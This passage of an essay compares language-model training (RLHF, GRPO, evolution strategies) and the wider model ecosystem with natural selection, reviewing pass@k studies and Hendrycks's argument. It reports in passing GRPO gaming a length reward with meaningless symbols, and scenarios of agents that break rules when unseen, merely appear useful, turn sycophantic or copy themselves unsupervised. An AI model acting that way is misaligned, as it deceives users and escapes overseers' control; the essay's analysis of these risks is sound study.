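With three weights instead of two, a random direction has about a 1 in 15 chance of lying within 30° of straight uphill. With 100, the chance is about one in 10^31, so no practical number of random tries would reliably find a direction that close to the gradient.

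Even so, Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits using only 20 tries per step. It reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps, where guessing would give about 10%. They suggest that this worked because many directions are good enough. When they calculated gradient steps from different batches of four images, the steps typically pointed about 80° apart. The training result supports random search as a training method, but it doesn't show that the search was taking gradient steps, because the theorem concerns an unlimited number of tries and the experiment used only 20 per step.

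One of their findings makes the comparison with biology somewhat closer for RLHF than for pretraining. About half of all small random changes helped a network with random weights, which would be unrealistic for an organism, and none helped a fully trained network. When a trained network began learning digits that had been left out of its earlier training, the mix of helpful and harmful changes matched Gillespie and Orr's model. RLHF also starts from a network that is already good at something else.

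### Grimmer's test

*Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) offers the sharpest formal test so far of whether an optimiser moves as an evolving population would. Grimmer calls Frank's law "taxonomic rather than generative". It can sort the parts of any optimiser into metric, force, bias and noise, but it does not show what kind of reproduction or mortality would produce them, or whether any would. Adam, for example, fits Frank's law but fails Grimmer's test. Grimmer also objects that Frank adds the noise to complete the law instead of deriving it from chance events in a population.

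Grimmer assumes that organisms reproduce asexually and that their fitness does not depend on how common other types are. Each generation, the share of every genotype grows in proportion to its fitness. Mutation then spreads the offspring around their parents with a variance of μ² in every direction, whether or not the changes help. The population as a whole changes without randomness, much as the geneticist Ronald Fisher thought large populations do.

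Calculating how the whole population will evolve is usually too difficult, so Grimmer divides the population into parts. Each part can evolve separately because asexual organisms don't interbreed and, by assumption, the fitness of one part doesn't depend on the others. Adding the evolved parts together, weighted by how much each has grown, gives exactly the same result as evolving the whole population at once.

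Suppose one such part has a narrow, bell-shaped spread of genotypes with variance V. In each generation, its average moves by V times the slope of log fitness, as in Lande's equation, and mutation adds μ² to its variance. After enough generations, the part is too spread out for the calculation to remain accurate, so Grimmer continues with only a smaller, randomly chosen part of it, and the resulting sequence of parts is a lineage.

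The drawback of choosing a part at random is that the average shifts by a random amount, even though the spread narrows. Suppose the heights in a crowd have a variance of 49 cm², and we divide the crowd into groups whose heights each have a variance of 25 cm². If all the distributions are bell-shaped, the group averages have a variance of 49 − 25 = 24 cm².

The same subtraction gives Grimmer's noise relation. After mutation, the lineage's variance is V + μ². If we continue with a part whose variance is V_next, its average shifts at random with a variance of

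W = μ²I − (V_next − V),

where I means that mutation is equally strong in every direction. For a single weight, we can leave it out. The table takes V = 0.010 and μ² = 0.001.

| Variance of the next part | Required noise variance W | Typical size of the random shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.055 |
| 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.012 | −0.001 | impossible |

Since V corresponds to the step size, the table also describes how an optimiser has to behave. If the step size is constant, W equals μ², so the noise is constant too. The step size can shrink only if there is more noise than this and grow only if there is less, and it can never grow by more than μ² per step.

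Developers often reduce the step size during training, for example by making it c/t at step t. The required noise is then μ² + c/(t² + t). With c = 0.1, the second term is 0.05 at the first step and 0.0009 at the tenth.

Gradient descent passes the test once a developer adds this noise. If we count reward as log fitness, each step moves the weights by V times the slope plus a random shift, exactly as the average of a lineage moves. In Grimmer's account, the random batches of training data correspond to an environment that differs from one generation to the next, like wet and dry years on an island, and do not supply the noise. The match also requires that the slope stay nearly constant across the lineage's spread and that V not depend on the slope at the lineage's new position.

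Gradient descent can match the equation for selection even without noise. If the step size is constant and μ² is zero, the noise relation gives W = 0. This describes a lineage that already varies but has no mutation. Its average moves as ordinary gradient descent does, to the accuracy of Grimmer's approximation.

### Why Adam fails

Adam fails because of its momentum, which adjusts the weights using a running average of recent slopes so that they keep moving across flat stretches. Suppose each new average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current slope. If the slope has been 1 for a long time and then drops to 0, the average is still 0.9 after one step and 0.35 after ten. The weights keep moving in the old direction even though no direction is now better than another.

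In Grimmer's model, by contrast, if all members of an evolving lineage have the same fitness, the lineage's average changes only by chance, however strongly selection favoured one direction in the past.

Grimmer's repair multiplies the momentum by a number that depends on how well the current slope agrees with past ones. The number is 1 if they are the same, which gives the momentum its usual effect, and 0 if the current slope is zero or at right angles to the past ones. This amounts to following a part of the population that varies most in the direction of past success, so that it responds strongly when selection still favours that direction. The repair also adds the required noise and uses only earlier slopes to scale each step.

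Grimmer compared the two versions on a standard test problem, a narrow, curving ridge that leads up to a peak. Both followed the ridge. Ordinary gradient descent with the required noise did not, because the steep sides required a step size of about 0.000003. Mutation had a variance of 0.0001, so the noise outweighed the effect of the slope.

By this test, standard Adam does not faithfully simulate evolution when used for RLHF. However, failing the test is weak evidence about whether there is a population, because Adam without momentum passes after small adjustments even though it also trains a single network with no rivals.

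### A simulated population

Grimmer's assumptions suit an RLHF run fairly well. No set of weights comes from two parents, so the asexual model applies. The assumption about fitness also holds, because the members of Grimmer's population would be whole networks, and each network's average reward, including the KL penalty, depends only on its own weights. This is true even though the penalty lowers a response's net reward as the network produces it more often.

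But these other networks do not exist. In Grimmer's method, the computer stores a lineage's average and variance, but not its members. However accurate its predictions are, the method only represents a population, like the spreadsheet of finches, whereas Avida contains one.

If someone removed the birds with the largest and smallest beaks from Daphne Major, the variance in beak size would fall, and the next drought would change the average less. Nobody can do the same to gradient descent, because there are no extreme networks to remove. A developer can make the next change in the weights smaller by reducing the step size, but this changes a setting rather than the members of a population.

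Grimmer regards the parts of the population as real groups of individuals, and holds that lineages really acquire adaptations. This is true of the population that the calculation represents. A defender of the comparison might cite this view in reply, but it doesn't follow that the computer contains such a population. Grimmer mostly calls the optimisers simulations and recommends them to biologists as tools, which requires only that their results be accurate.

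An ordinary RLHF run also leaves out most of the competition between lineages, because it follows only one path. To recover the whole population, one has to follow many lineages and weight each by its accumulated growth. If two lineages start at the same size and log fitness averages 0.2 per generation in one and 0.1 in the other, the first will be about 148 times as large as the second after 50 generations.

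How much selection appears within a lineage also depends on how finely one divides the population. In Grimmer's extreme case, each lineage follows a single individual in each generation, so V is always zero. The lineage then moves entirely at random, and selection appears only in the weights that different lineages receive at the end. Dividing the population this way doesn't change how it evolves as a whole. The same evolution can therefore be described with gradient steps or with random walks, depending on how one divides the population.

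Judged by its causal organisation, gradient descent on the weights is only analogous to natural selection, even where the equations match exactly. To count as natural selection, it would need varied networks whose differences affected which of them left descendants. Fine-tuning by evolution strategies meets part of this requirement, because it creates altered copies of the network and tests them.

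## Testing by experiment whether training selects or redirects

Selection among variants and the redirection of a single system can follow the same equation, so we need experiments to tell them apart. Biologists had a similar problem with bacteria. When a virus attacks a dish of bacteria, a few cells usually survive and grow into resistant colonies. Either contact with the virus made those cells resistant, or they were already resistant and the virus killed the others. *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production* calls the first explanation directed change.

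### The fluctuation test

In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found a way to decide between the two explanations by counting colonies (described in Greenspan and Kukan, 2024, *Historical Highlight*). They grew many small cultures of the gut bacterium *E. coli* separately, exposed each to the virus and counted the survivors. For comparison, they took ten samples from one large culture and treated them the same way.

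If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant when it meets the virus, so the number of resistant cells should differ little between cultures. If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the number depends heavily on when they occur. Suppose a culture grows from one cell to 1,024 in ten doublings. A mutation in one of the first two cells leaves 512 resistant cells, while a mutation in one cell after eight doublings leaves only four. Most cultures should therefore have few resistant cells, and a rare one should have a very large number, called a "jackpot".

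If each new cell in this example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mutating, the cultures end up with about 10 resistant cells on average, with a variance of about 1,000. If the virus instead made an average of 10 cells per culture resistant, the variance would be only about 10. The samples from the large culture all share one history, so they should vary little under either explanation. Their variance measures how much variation comes from sampling and counting alone.

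In three experiments with a single large culture, the variances in the number of resistant bacteria were 3.8, 15 and 27. Among separate small cultures, they ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. Many small cultures had no resistant bacteria and a few had hundreds. *Criticality in the Luria-Delbrück model with an arbitrary mutation rate* (2024) identifies the large ratio of variance to average as the key result. Luria and Delbrück concluded that the resistant bacteria had arisen before exposure to the virus.

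They wisely limited this conclusion to the bacterium and virus they had used. Their strain happened to lack a working CRISPR-Cas system, a defence that lets bacteria store pieces of a virus's DNA and recognise it later. Perhaps half of all bacteria have one, and Greenspan and Kukan think the results would have been less clear with such a strain. Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues (2017), in *Luria-Delbruck, revisited*, go further and argue that the experiment does not rule out Lamarckian evolution, in which the environment causes heritable changes. The high variance rules out directed change as the only source of resistance, but some directed change could still have contributed. If the virus made another 10 cells per culture resistant in the example above, the variance would rise only from about 1,000 to 1,010.

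For a language model, the corresponding question is whether the starting model already produced the responses that training makes common. Researchers can investigate this more directly than Luria and Delbrück could, because they can keep a copy of the starting model and sample from it. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. A response is therefore present to some degree, unlike a resistant bacterium, which is either in the flask or not, and researchers have to ask how many attempts the starting model would need to produce it.

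### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses to a problem is correct. If each response is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 0.001 probability of giving a correct response, at least one correct response will appear in 100 samples about 10% of the time, in 1,000 samples about 63% of the time and in 3,000 samples about 95% of the time. A thousand failures therefore don't show that the model cannot solve a problem. Even if that probability were 0.003, all 1,000 samples would fail about one time in 20.

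Training can raise pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises the success rate to 50% on eight of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other two, pass@1 rises to 40% but pass@256 drops to 80%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models trained with checked answers. They compared open models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-weight starting model was about 9 percentage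 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results.

A model given hundreds of attempts might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems the models had solved. In one set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had solved 25 of these hardest problems and reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

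They also took two competition problems and measured how probable the trained model's responses were under the starting model. These were about as probable as the starting model's own more likely responses. Two problems are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the other findings. Training seems mostly to have made responses that the starting model already produced occasionally more common.

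Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning, had the opposite effect. The distilled model beat its starting model at every number of attempts. Distillation is instruction in Darden and Cain's sense, since the stronger model supplies templates. Coverage grew with distillation but shrank when the model learned only from its own attempts, as one would expect if reinforcement learning selects among existing responses.

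This is good evidence that the variants come first, but it doesn't show that the weights change by selection. A step of reinforcement learning acts directly only on responses the model has sampled, and this would also be true if the step were a calculated redirection of the weights, because it would have nothing else to calculate from. Luria and Delbrück's test was also only about where the variants came from. It didn't need to show that resistant bacteria multiply, because nobody doubted that, but it is in doubt whether anything multiplies in RLHF.

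### Problems gained and lost

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that sufficiently long reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve, especially in areas where the starting model is weak. They used GRPO with a KL penalty, which keeps the model being trained close to a reference model, and periodically replaced the reference with a more recent version of the trained model. Each replacement allowed training to move further from the original starting point.

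Four researchers worked on both *ProRL* and *The Invisible Leash*, which checks two ProRL models problem by problem. Wu and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one response was correct. They allowed between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts for the ProRL and 14-billion-weight models, and 256 for the small OLMo model.

| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
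|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion weights | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Most of the improvement was in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but the original model also solved every problem within 2,048 attempts, as the ProRL model did. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 4% to 28%, but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 40% to 30%.

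Some of the gains and losses must be due to chance. A problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a 56% chance of counting as solved after 8,192 attempts, so two tests of the same model would disagree about it nearly half the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so it poorly explains 48 gains against 175 losses.

*ProRL*'s claim still holds in a weaker form. The second version made 48 gains, 39 of them outside mathematics. On a few tasks, the first version stayed ahead no matter how many attempts both models had.

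Selection can also produce such gains, though they may look like evidence of directed change. In Avida, the logic function EQU took many mutations to evolve, so a sample of the original ancestor's immediate offspring would not have contained it, whereas Luria and Delbrück's bacteria needed only one mutation. When a long training run reaches a solution that the starting model essentially never produces, one has to look at the intermediate steps. If each step first appeared by chance in a rewarded response, the solution arose in the same way as EQU.

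Wu and colleagues also trained two versions of one starting model on the same problems. One imitated worked solutions, and the other used DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation scored higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Imitation kept or increased the number of solvable problems on all six tests, while DAPO reduced it on four. This is stronger evidence for the contrast with distillation, because the starting model and the problems were the same.

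### Newer evidence on what training adds

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 is a poor measure of whether a model has learned anything new. If one of eight responses to a problem is correct, the problem's pass@256, the estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of responses and leave it unable to solve other problems. In one of the paper's runs, pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

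They then looked at problems that the starting model had failed all 256 times. During training, the model learned to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve more problems that it could solve before. In a further experiment, they trained only on problems where all eight sampled responses were wrong. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult tests, although training had not yet rewarded any correct response.

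That result looks more like redirection than any result in the earlier studies. With ordinary GRPO, the model would learn nothing from such a group, but Chen and colleagues gave every wrong response a reward of −1, which pushes the model away from it.

But culling could have a similar effect. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 90%, other wrong answers share 9.9%, and the right answer has 0.1%. If training halves the weight of the common wrong answer and leaves the other weights unchanged, the right answer rises to 0.18%, and its pass@256 goes from 23% to 37%. Culling cannot change the ratio between the right answer and the untouched wrong ones, so measuring that ratio would show whether training on failures does more than free up probability for other answers.

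A rare solution is also easy to lose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training is most harmful on problems that the starting model can solve only through repeated sampling. Haldane's new mutations are also easily lost while they are rare. The paper's remedy is to keep the model close to its starting behaviour on those problems and let training sharpen it only where correct answers are already common enough to see.

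Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether training only makes likely responses more likely. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling aims to draw each response from the starting model in proportion to the fourth power of its probability. A response twice as probable as another then becomes 16 times as probable, whether or not it is correct.

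Power sampling gave no consistent improvement on the AIME problems. On an easier test, it recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training, depending on the model. Training must therefore do more than exaggerate existing preferences. This result is expected whether training selects or redirects, because both processes use the rewards and power sampling doesn't.

In another experiment, the starting model wrote almost everything, but took the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the starting model. Many of the trained model's choices were evidently useful in themselves, and gaining them did not require its loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues say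 this does not prove that training created solutions the starting model lacked.

The trained model's habits also show how hard it is to tell a useless quirk from a useful trait. It nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright" raised its accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2%, so the phrase may not have spread merely because it happened to occur in correct responses. Writing "Wait" was another of the trained model's habits, but forcing the starting model to write it at fixed kinds of places lowered accuracy to 4.5%. The trained model had learned largely when to write such things.

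*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that training changed which outputs a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (November 2026) finds that training can teach a model the intended strategy for the training problems, but that the model may switch to a brittle strategy on harder, unfamiliar ones. This second result is consistent with selection, which favours a trait only under the conditions in which it is tested, but any other training method limited to the same problems could also produce it.

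All of this evidence comes from training in which answers are checked as right or wrong, mostly on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Companies train larger models with much more reinforcement learning, so the cumulative effects could be much greater in those models. RLHF may also differ, because a model of human preferences gives more finely graded scores than right or wrong.

### Replacing gradients with evolution strategies

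Another kind of experiment is to train the same model on the same task without gradients. An evolution strategy does this by trying random changes to the weights and moving towards those that score best. The idea is old, but *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first successful use of one to train all the weights of language models with billions of parameters.

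In each round, the computer makes 30 altered copies of the network by adding a small random number to every weight. Each copy answers the training problems and receives a score. The computer subtracts the average score from each copy's score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. It multiplies each copy's random changes by the result, averages over the copies, and adds a small multiple of this average to the original network's weights.

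Suppose we copy a one-weight model twice, raising the weight by 0.001 in the first copy and lowering it by 0.001 in the second. The first scores 0.6 and the second 0.4, so their adjusted scores are +1 and −1. With the settings Qiu and colleagues used, the original model's weight goes up by 0.0005. Both copies contribute equally to this increase, because the update moves the weight towards the better copy's value and away from the worse copy's.

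This method is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is, because the networks vary and their success affects the result. But none of the copies becomes a parent. A pigeon breeder who worked this way would measure 30 chicks, breed from none of them and adjust the original bird. A genetic algorithm gives the best networks offspring. Qiu and colleagues mention that researchers had used one on networks of up to about four million weights, far smaller than today's language models.

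In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues found that evolution strategies performed about as well as reinforcement learning on games and control tasks, but the method used 10,000 copies of the model per round and needed more data. Many researchers expected random search to be hopeless with billions of weights. Qiu and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, it can reach 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. For GRPO, it shows the better of two versions.

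| Weights | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |

The smallest model almost never solved a puzzle, so reinforcement learning had hardly any successes to reward. Random changes to the weights may have produced slightly better networks, giving the evolution strategy improvements to build on. If so, the variants available to training depend on whether it varies responses or weights, and one method may find a solution that the other misses.

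Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, rewarding it only for matching the length of the shortest correct one. GRPO with little or no KL penalty sometimes gamed this reward by producing a few meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy did not, even though it had no KL penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the evolution strategy favours weights whose neighbours also score well. Suppose a trick scores 1.0 but works only in a narrow range of weights, while honest short answers score 0.8 over a wide range. Random changes to the weights would break the trick, so its average score may be far below 0.8. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model on one simple task.

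### Why equal scores do not show equal processes

Evolution strategies have not outperformed GRPO in every study. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested Qiu and colleagues' method on two small models and four tasks. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons, though most of the differences were small. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the evolution strategy reached 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. For the same model and puzzle, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for the evolution strategy and 14.8% for GRPO. Scores evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up and test each method, so a lead in one study is weak evidence about the method and even weaker evidence about what kind of process it is.

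Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found similar scores on four tasks with a 4-billion-weight model, then compared how the weights had changed. They trained on the four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds of the evolution strategy for each. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual weights.

| Rounds of evolution strategy | Its change in the weights | Change expected from chance alone | GRPO's change by the same stage |
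|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.5 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.0 | 173.2 | 1.84 |

The third column follows from their theory. If a weight doesn't affect the score, the evolution strategy moves it at random, and the random moves build up like the steps of a drunk person walking. The squared size of the total change should then be

(step size)² × number of weights × rounds / number of copies.

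Squaring the step size of 0.00075, multiplying by 4 billion weights and 100 rounds, and dividing by 30 copies gives 7,500, whose square root is 86.6. Nearly all of the change in the weights was therefore unrelated to success, and biologists would call that change drift.

The changes made by the two methods were nearly at right angles to each other, but the drift would produce this even if the methods had found similar solutions. If the evolution strategy's change after the first task had consisted of GRPO's entire change plus random movement in other directions, the angle between the two changes would still have been about 89.3°, because GRPO's change would have been only 1/87 as long as the evolution strategy's. Hoy and colleagues also mixed the two final networks in various proportions, and the mixtures did about as well as the originals. The methods may have learned much the same thing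 and differed mainly in how far they drifted while learning it.

The wandering also affects skills outside the training task. While training a model on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues tested it on an older skill, choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions. With the evolution strategy, accuracy on the older skill fell about 10% below its best and kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. With GRPO, it stayed stable. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, but scores on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 points with GRPO.

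By the formula above, using four times as many copies would halve the random movement. Forgetting may therefore result from the small number of copies, as drift does from small population size, rather than from selection itself.

Equal scores cannot show that two methods are the same process when one has changed the weights about 90 times as much as the other. The bakeries that mechanised by replacement and those that mechanised by buying machines also ended up with the same figures. Matching changes in the weights would not show that the processes are the same either. Whitelam and colleagues proved that random changes that a computer keeps or rejects can average out to gradient descent. Grimmer's noise relation can also make gradient descent behave like an evolving lineage.

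### Measurements that would tell the verdicts apart

None of these studies ran a fluctuation test on training itself, though it would be simple in principle. Researchers could choose a problem with an unusual solution that the starting model produces once in 10,000 attempts, and train 50 copies of the model separately. A run with 300 steps and eight responses per step takes 2,400 samples, so it has a 21% chance of producing the solution. If training can only amplify solutions the model happens to produce, this one should become common in at most about a fifth of the runs, and make up the largest share of responses in runs where it appeared early. If training leads the model towards the solution even when it hasn't produced it, as imitation of a worked answer does, the runs should have similar results. The researchers would need to train on that problem alone, because gains from other problems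 through the shared weights would make the two outcomes harder to distinguish.

Researchers could also measure the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded responses, which stays constant under the replicator equation but not under the ordinary policy gradient. Sampling adds chance differences, so they would have to average over many runs.

Indirect evidence suggests that the ratio changes. Chen and colleagues describe probability concentrating on fewer and fewer correct responses. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses to a problem had an average of 15.6 different openings before training and 3.2 after. But opening with "Alright" improved accuracy, so the openings were not equally rewarded in practice.

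Rewarding correct answers does not by itself determine how often a model uses each correct method. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, prove for a simplified case that a model gets the same reward whether it always uses one correct method or uses several. With a small extra reward for variety, the best policy keeps using all of them.

They tried a similar idea on a model trained without an answer key, using the majority vote among its own answers instead. Training by majority vote alone cut pass@16 on the 2025 AIME problems from 30.0% to 18.5%. With a bonus for unusual reasoning and two other measures to preserve variety, pass@16 rose to 42.0%. It still reached 37.4% without the bonus, so the other two measures accounted for much of the gain.

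Even a clear result on the ratio would be better evidence of which equation training follows than of whether anything reproduces. To test for reproduction, researchers could plant a harmless oddity, such as a rare turn of phrase, in a single rewarded response. If later responses descend from particular earlier ones, the phrase should keep appearing with the solution method used in that response. If they come from a shared record, the phrase should become part of the model's general habits or disappear.

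In the table, "sibling" means selection among existing variants without reproduction.

| Measurement | Expected of natural selection | Expected of a sibling | Expected if training redirects one system | Made so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the starting model already produce the solutions that become common? | Yes at first, though many rounds can add new ones | The same | Not necessarily | Yes. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that it mostly can, and Chen and colleagues found exceptions |
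| Does a rare solution spread only in runs where it happens to turn up? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not in these studies |
| Do equally rewarded responses keep their ratio? | Yes, apart from chance | Only under some training rules | Only under some training rules | Indirect evidence only |
| Do wrong responses do more than leave room for others? | No | Possibly | Yes | In part. Chen and colleagues trained on failures alone but did not separate the two effects |
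| Can researchers trace a harmless oddity to one earlier response? | Yes | No | No | Not in these studies |
| Does the next change in the weights depend on which altered networks exist? | Yes, through the ones that leave descendants | Yes, without descendants | No | Known from the design: yes for evolution strategies, no for GRPO |

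## Judging selection among whole models

An RLHF run changes a single model, but companies train many models and build new ones from those that do well. Natural selection could therefore act on whole models even if nothing reproduces within a run.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, restated as variation, retention and differential fitness. AI systems vary because armies, companies and private users want them for different jobs. Retention means that later systems resemble earlier ones, which happens when developers copy and modify a model, train a new one to imitate it, or reuse its design and data. Fitness differs because users adopt some systems more than others, and rivals imitate the popular ones. Hendrycks thinks web browsers already evolve this way. After Google's Chrome overtook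 Internet Explorer, Microsoft moved to a new browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

Retention is a weaker condition than inheritance from a parent. Hendrycks says retention doesn't require reproduction, and cites the Price equation to support this. But the Price equation also applies to flasks of solution, so it can't show which conditions natural selection needs. A pigeon's pecks also meet the retention condition, since later pecks resemble earlier ones. The argument is safer if it relies on models with identifiable parents.

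Hendrycks then argues that selection among AI systems will favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Suppose one trading agent is told never to break the law, and another is told only to avoid getting caught. The second can do everything the first can and sometimes more, so it should earn slightly more. If it leaves 1.05 copies each round for every one its rival leaves, its share of all agents will grow from 1% to 57% in 100 rounds. Hendrycks expects the rounds to become very short, because people or AI systems can change software much faster than organisms breed.

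### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that it is much less Darwinian than the evolution of wild animals. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's view that natural selection comes in degrees. Engineers understand their systems well enough to predict some of the changes that will help, so variation is partly directed. Engineers can also make a large change at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps.

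Companies also borrow from their competitors, so a new model might take its weights from one predecessor and its training method from a rival company, whereas a finch inherits from two parents. The more this happens, the less the history of models looks like a branching tree. Boudry and Friederich put the most weight on people deciding which systems get successors.

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their breeding. By that test, AI models are domesticated. Boudry (2025), in a summary also called *The Selfish Machine*, points out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. A process can meet Lewontin's conditions without favouring selfishness, as dog breeding shows. Dogs vary in temperament and inherit some of it, and breeders have let friendly dogs have more puppies, which has mostly made dogs less aggressive.

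Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses a minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, then uses what blind selection does in nature to predict that AI will be selfish. Hendrycks is right that Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish natural from artificial selection, but the distinction matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

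This criticism is correct, but it doesn't refute all of Hendrycks's argument. The example of the trading agents requires only buyers who reward profit and don't see how an agent made it. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people breed fighting dogs and armies may want lethal machines. They expect competition to make AI safer if customers care about safety, as it did with airliners. But passengers hear about crashes, while a customer may never discover that a model only appears to be useful. Appearing useful without being so is one of the traits Hendrycks expects to spread. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich but predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI sycophantic.

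Both sides agree that selfish AI systems could evolve if systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that ecosystem scenarios are further off than they suggest.

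AI systems that design their own successors would not necessarily be feral. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide, at least at first, which lineages get computing resources. The systems would then direct variation while people still controlled selection.

### Family trees of real models

Parents are much easier to identify among models than among responses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and can record which model a new one came from. One of IBM's Granite models has 146 recorded descendants, in a family tree that spans five generations. Of its 18 direct offspring, five were fine-tuned (trained further) and 13 were compressed. Only two, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own.

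Laufer and colleagues compared the models' labels and descriptions, which cover traits such as language, task and licence. They did not compare the models' weights. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as expected if models inherit these traits. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than a parent and its offspring.

Random mutation would produce the opposite result. If a parent has 100 traits and each offspring changes ten of them at random, parent and offspring share 90 traits, but two offspring share only about 81. If both offspring make the same ten changes, they share all 100. Developers apparently tend to change the same things in the same direction, for example by turning multilingual models into English-only ones. (Some of the likeness may come from developers describing their models in similar ways.)

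These trees are good evidence of descent and directed variation, but not of selection. The trend towards English is a difference between parents and offspring, so it belongs to the Price equation's second sum. It could occur even if every model had the same number of offspring. To show selection, researchers would need evidence that some trait caused models to have more descendants. Developers probably prefer to build on models that perform well, but a model may also have many descendants because its maker is famous or it came out early.

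*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that modern AI systems lack heritable variation because most models are single systems that cannot generate it by themselves. That may be true of individual models, but members of a population don't have to create their own variation. An enzyme made the copying errors in Spiegelman's RNA, and developers can introduce changes into models.

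### Training as part of development

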